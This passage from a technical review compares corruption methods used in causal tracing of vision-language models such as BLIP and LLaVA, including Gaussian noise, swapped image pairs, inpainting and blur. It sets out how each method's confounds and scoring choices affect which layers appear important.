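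### What else changes within a pair

Two photographs with matching labels can differ in much more than one attribute. The puppy may be close to the camera and the goat far away, and the grass and light may differ too. Pairs from Facial Expressions can show different people, and a pair contrasting modern and ancient architecture usually shows different buildings. Restoring a state from the clean run restores whatever information that state contains about all these differences.

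Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that incidental differences between the images matter little, because vision transformers can recognise objects in varied surroundings. But a trace measures changes in probability, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. Merlo and colleagues' experiments also showed that models name objects more accurately when the objects suit the scene. A simple control would be to swap in another image of a puppy on grass. If this lowers the probability of "puppy", part of the measured effect comes from the incidental differences.

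Inpainting keeps the background fixed. Golovanevsky and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the clean photograph, a mask and a caption for the altered scene, and the model repainted the masked part. In one example, they changed a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The method worked better with simple words like "grass" than with words like "meadow". Some results looked visibly different from the original picture or had defects such as extra fingers, and BLIP might respond to these defects as well as to the intended change.

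Natural and inpainted pairs produced very similar module heatmaps for BLIP. This is some of the best evidence for the method. Only the natural pairs have different backgrounds and only the inpainted pairs have painting defects, so neither flaw is likely to explain the middle-layer effects by itself. However, the heatmaps were again compared by eye, and inpainting still changes the object's outline and the texture around it.

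Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, also used inpainting, but to remove an object instead of replacing it. They wanted to find which connections between components an image classifier needs to recognise a class such as "zebra". Their corrupted images came from a dataset in which one program had outlined the object and another had filled the gap with plausible background. They chose this method so that a drop in performance would reflect the missing object and not an unnatural image. Removal suits a classifier, but there is no particular wrong answer to compare with the right one, so it does not show whether a component distinguishes a zebra from a horse or only from an empty field.

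Pairs of separate photographs are also less suitable for restoring LLaVA's visual tokens, because their patches do not line up with each other. Noise and inpainting avoid this problem by altering a single image, which keeps the patches aligned. Li and colleagues criticise the image-pair study for leaving out visual tokens.

### Three noise traces side by side

Li's pixel-noise study found effects in the middle layers of LLaVA, so noise experiments do not always locate effects in the last layer. The table compares the noise experiments in the three studies.

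| | Palit and colleagues | Golovanevsky and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BLIP | BLIP, and LLaVA according to the text | LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat |
| Injection point | Output patch embeddings | Image embeddings, apparently as in Palit's study | Pixels |
| Noise scale | ν = 5, probably the spread of a multiplier | Not stated | Not stated |
| Restored unit | Whole state | Output of an MLP, self-attention or cross-attention module | Whole state, attention output or MLP output |
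| Token | Each question token, and the decoder | Each question token | Seven groups, including visual tokens |
| Score | Recovery score | Rise in probability | Recovery score |
| Question | Open question about a colour | Choice between two options | Yes or no about a named object |
| Main effects with noise | Last layer of the question encoder, last three of the decoder | Last MLP layer | Visual tokens early, attention at the last token in the middle, last token's state late |

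The disagreement comes partly from which tokens were tested. Li's early effects appeared at visual tokens, which BLIP's question encoder doesn't have. Within LLaVA, effects also vary by token position. When Golovanevsky and colleagues swapped images and restored single attention heads at the correct option, the largest average effect on the logit difference was 0.016. At the word "Assistant:", which ends the prompt, some heads had average effects as high as 0.4, so tracing only the option words would have missed almost all of these heads' effect.

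Palit's trace restored whole states, while the image-pair trace restored single modules' outputs. This difference probably didn't create the middle-layer effects in the image-pair trace. A whole state contains everything the modules have contributed up to that point, so restoring it should usually repair at least as much as restoring one module's output. Yet Palit's trace showed less effect in the middle layers than the image-pair trace did.

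The choice of score also probably didn't cause the main disagreement, because Palit's and Golovanevsky's noise traces used different scores and both pointed to the end of BLIP's encoder. Dividing by the drop can still distort an average over many questions.

Model design and injection point are still plausible causes, and the three studies cannot separate them. BLIP attends repeatedly to the corrupted image, but it does the same with a swapped image, so this could explain the difference within Golovanevsky's study only if noise overwrites more of the repair than a swap does. Li's pixel noise passed through the image encoder first, which limits the size of the resulting vectors and may have left much of each object visible. The noise scales are unknown, so it is impossible to check how much each factor contributed.

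Noise and image pairs give roughly similar results for LLaVA's attention layers. Using noise, Li found the strongest attention effects at the last token in the middle layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in all three tasks. Twelve heads met this condition only for swapped images, and all were in layers 14 to 20 of 32. The two studies used different images, questions and scores, so a shared set-up does not explain the agreement. Li's noise trace also showed MLP effects in early and middle layers, which makes the claim that noise highlights only LLaVA's last MLP layer harder to accept without labelled results.

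*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* provides another counterexample, with noise added after the image encoder. In five models, it identifies attention and MLP outputs whose restoration helped more when the model's original answer was correct than when it was a hallucination. These were mainly in the middle and later layers. One of the models, Llama-3.2-Vision, receives the image through cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers, much as BLIP does in all 12. The highest-ranked output in Llama-3.2-Vision was the cross-attention in layer 3, so repeatedly attending to a noisy image does not always hide the effect of early layers. However, the ranking reflects the difference between correct and hallucinated answers rather than the size of the recovery, so the result doesn't directly contradict the BLIP traces.

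In the same study, setting the outputs of all these components to zero in an ordinary run without noise reduced accuracy to chance in every model. This supports the idea that the noise trace found components the models need. But the test removed between 11 and 29 module outputs at once, and the study's random control used milder scaling, so zeroing the same number of random components might also have greatly reduced accuracy.

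### Other comparisons on the same model

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between Gaussian noise and semantic image pairs with the amount of damage matched. Salazar and colleagues came closest with their random-pixel test on Qwen3-VL-4B, which covered object naming and two other tasks. They copied in the states of the question's words at every layer for both columns of results in the table.

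| Task | Images | Answers matching the copied states, with a different intact image | Correct answers from the copied states, with random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relation between two objects | Synthetic | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Relation between two objects | Natural | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position in the image | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
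| Position in the image | Natural | 89.9% | 95.8% |

The two tests nearly agree for relations between objects, because the model normally answers these through the question's words. They disagree completely for object names and for positions in synthetic images, which the model normally takes from the visual tokens. Whether noise misleads the experimenter depends on the task and the type of image, so checking it on one set of questions would not validate it for another.

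Some of these pairs also avoid the problem of mismatched photographs. For left-right questions about natural scenes, Salazar and colleagues mirrored the image, which keeps the same objects, colours and background. For the synthetic tasks, they drew coloured shapes so they could change only one attribute. Such pairs are better controlled than two photographs with similar labels, though they cover a narrow range of questions. The natural object-naming test had only 61 pairs, so the 3.3% represents two answers.

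The random-pixel test also shows how much the choice of score can matter. For positions in synthetic images, accuracy was 100% but the recovery score was only 0.08. The model gave little probability to the correct word and more to words such as "center", which were not among the permitted answers. Accuracy compared only the permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked first.

Kumar S and colleagues compared diffusion noise with blur, which is also unnatural but removes detail without adding any. The table gives the average peak score in each model's trace, with the standard deviation across runs.

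| Model | Diffusion noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.003 |
| InternVL-2 | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 ± 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |

Noise gave lower peaks than blur in three of the five models, whereas its peaks should be higher in all five if noise generally exaggerated effects. The clearest difference was in LLaVA-NeXT, where blur's peak was more than five standard errors higher. The differences for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 were between two and three standard errors, in opposite directions, and those for the other two models were about one standard error or less. The peaks don't show whether the same layers ranked highest under both corruptions, and the two corruptions may have done different amounts of damage.

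*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares four ways of removing LLaVA-1.5's visual features, though it does so to reduce hallucination rather than for causal tracing. Its method contrasts the model's ordinary output with its output when the features are missing. On a subset of the MMHal-Bench benchmark, the method scored 3.55 with zeros in place of the features, 3.48 with a learned "no image" vector, 3.22 with shuffled features and 3.15 with Gaussian noise of the same variance.

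The paper attributes the lower scores for shuffling and noise to partial information that remains in the features. This could explain the result for shuffling, which keeps every vector and changes only the order, but it cannot explain the result for noise, which replaced the features completely and was drawn independently of the image. LLaVA may instead treat random vectors as visual content and zeros more like a missing image. In a causal trace, the corrupted run would then reflect a response to false visual content as well as the loss of the real content.
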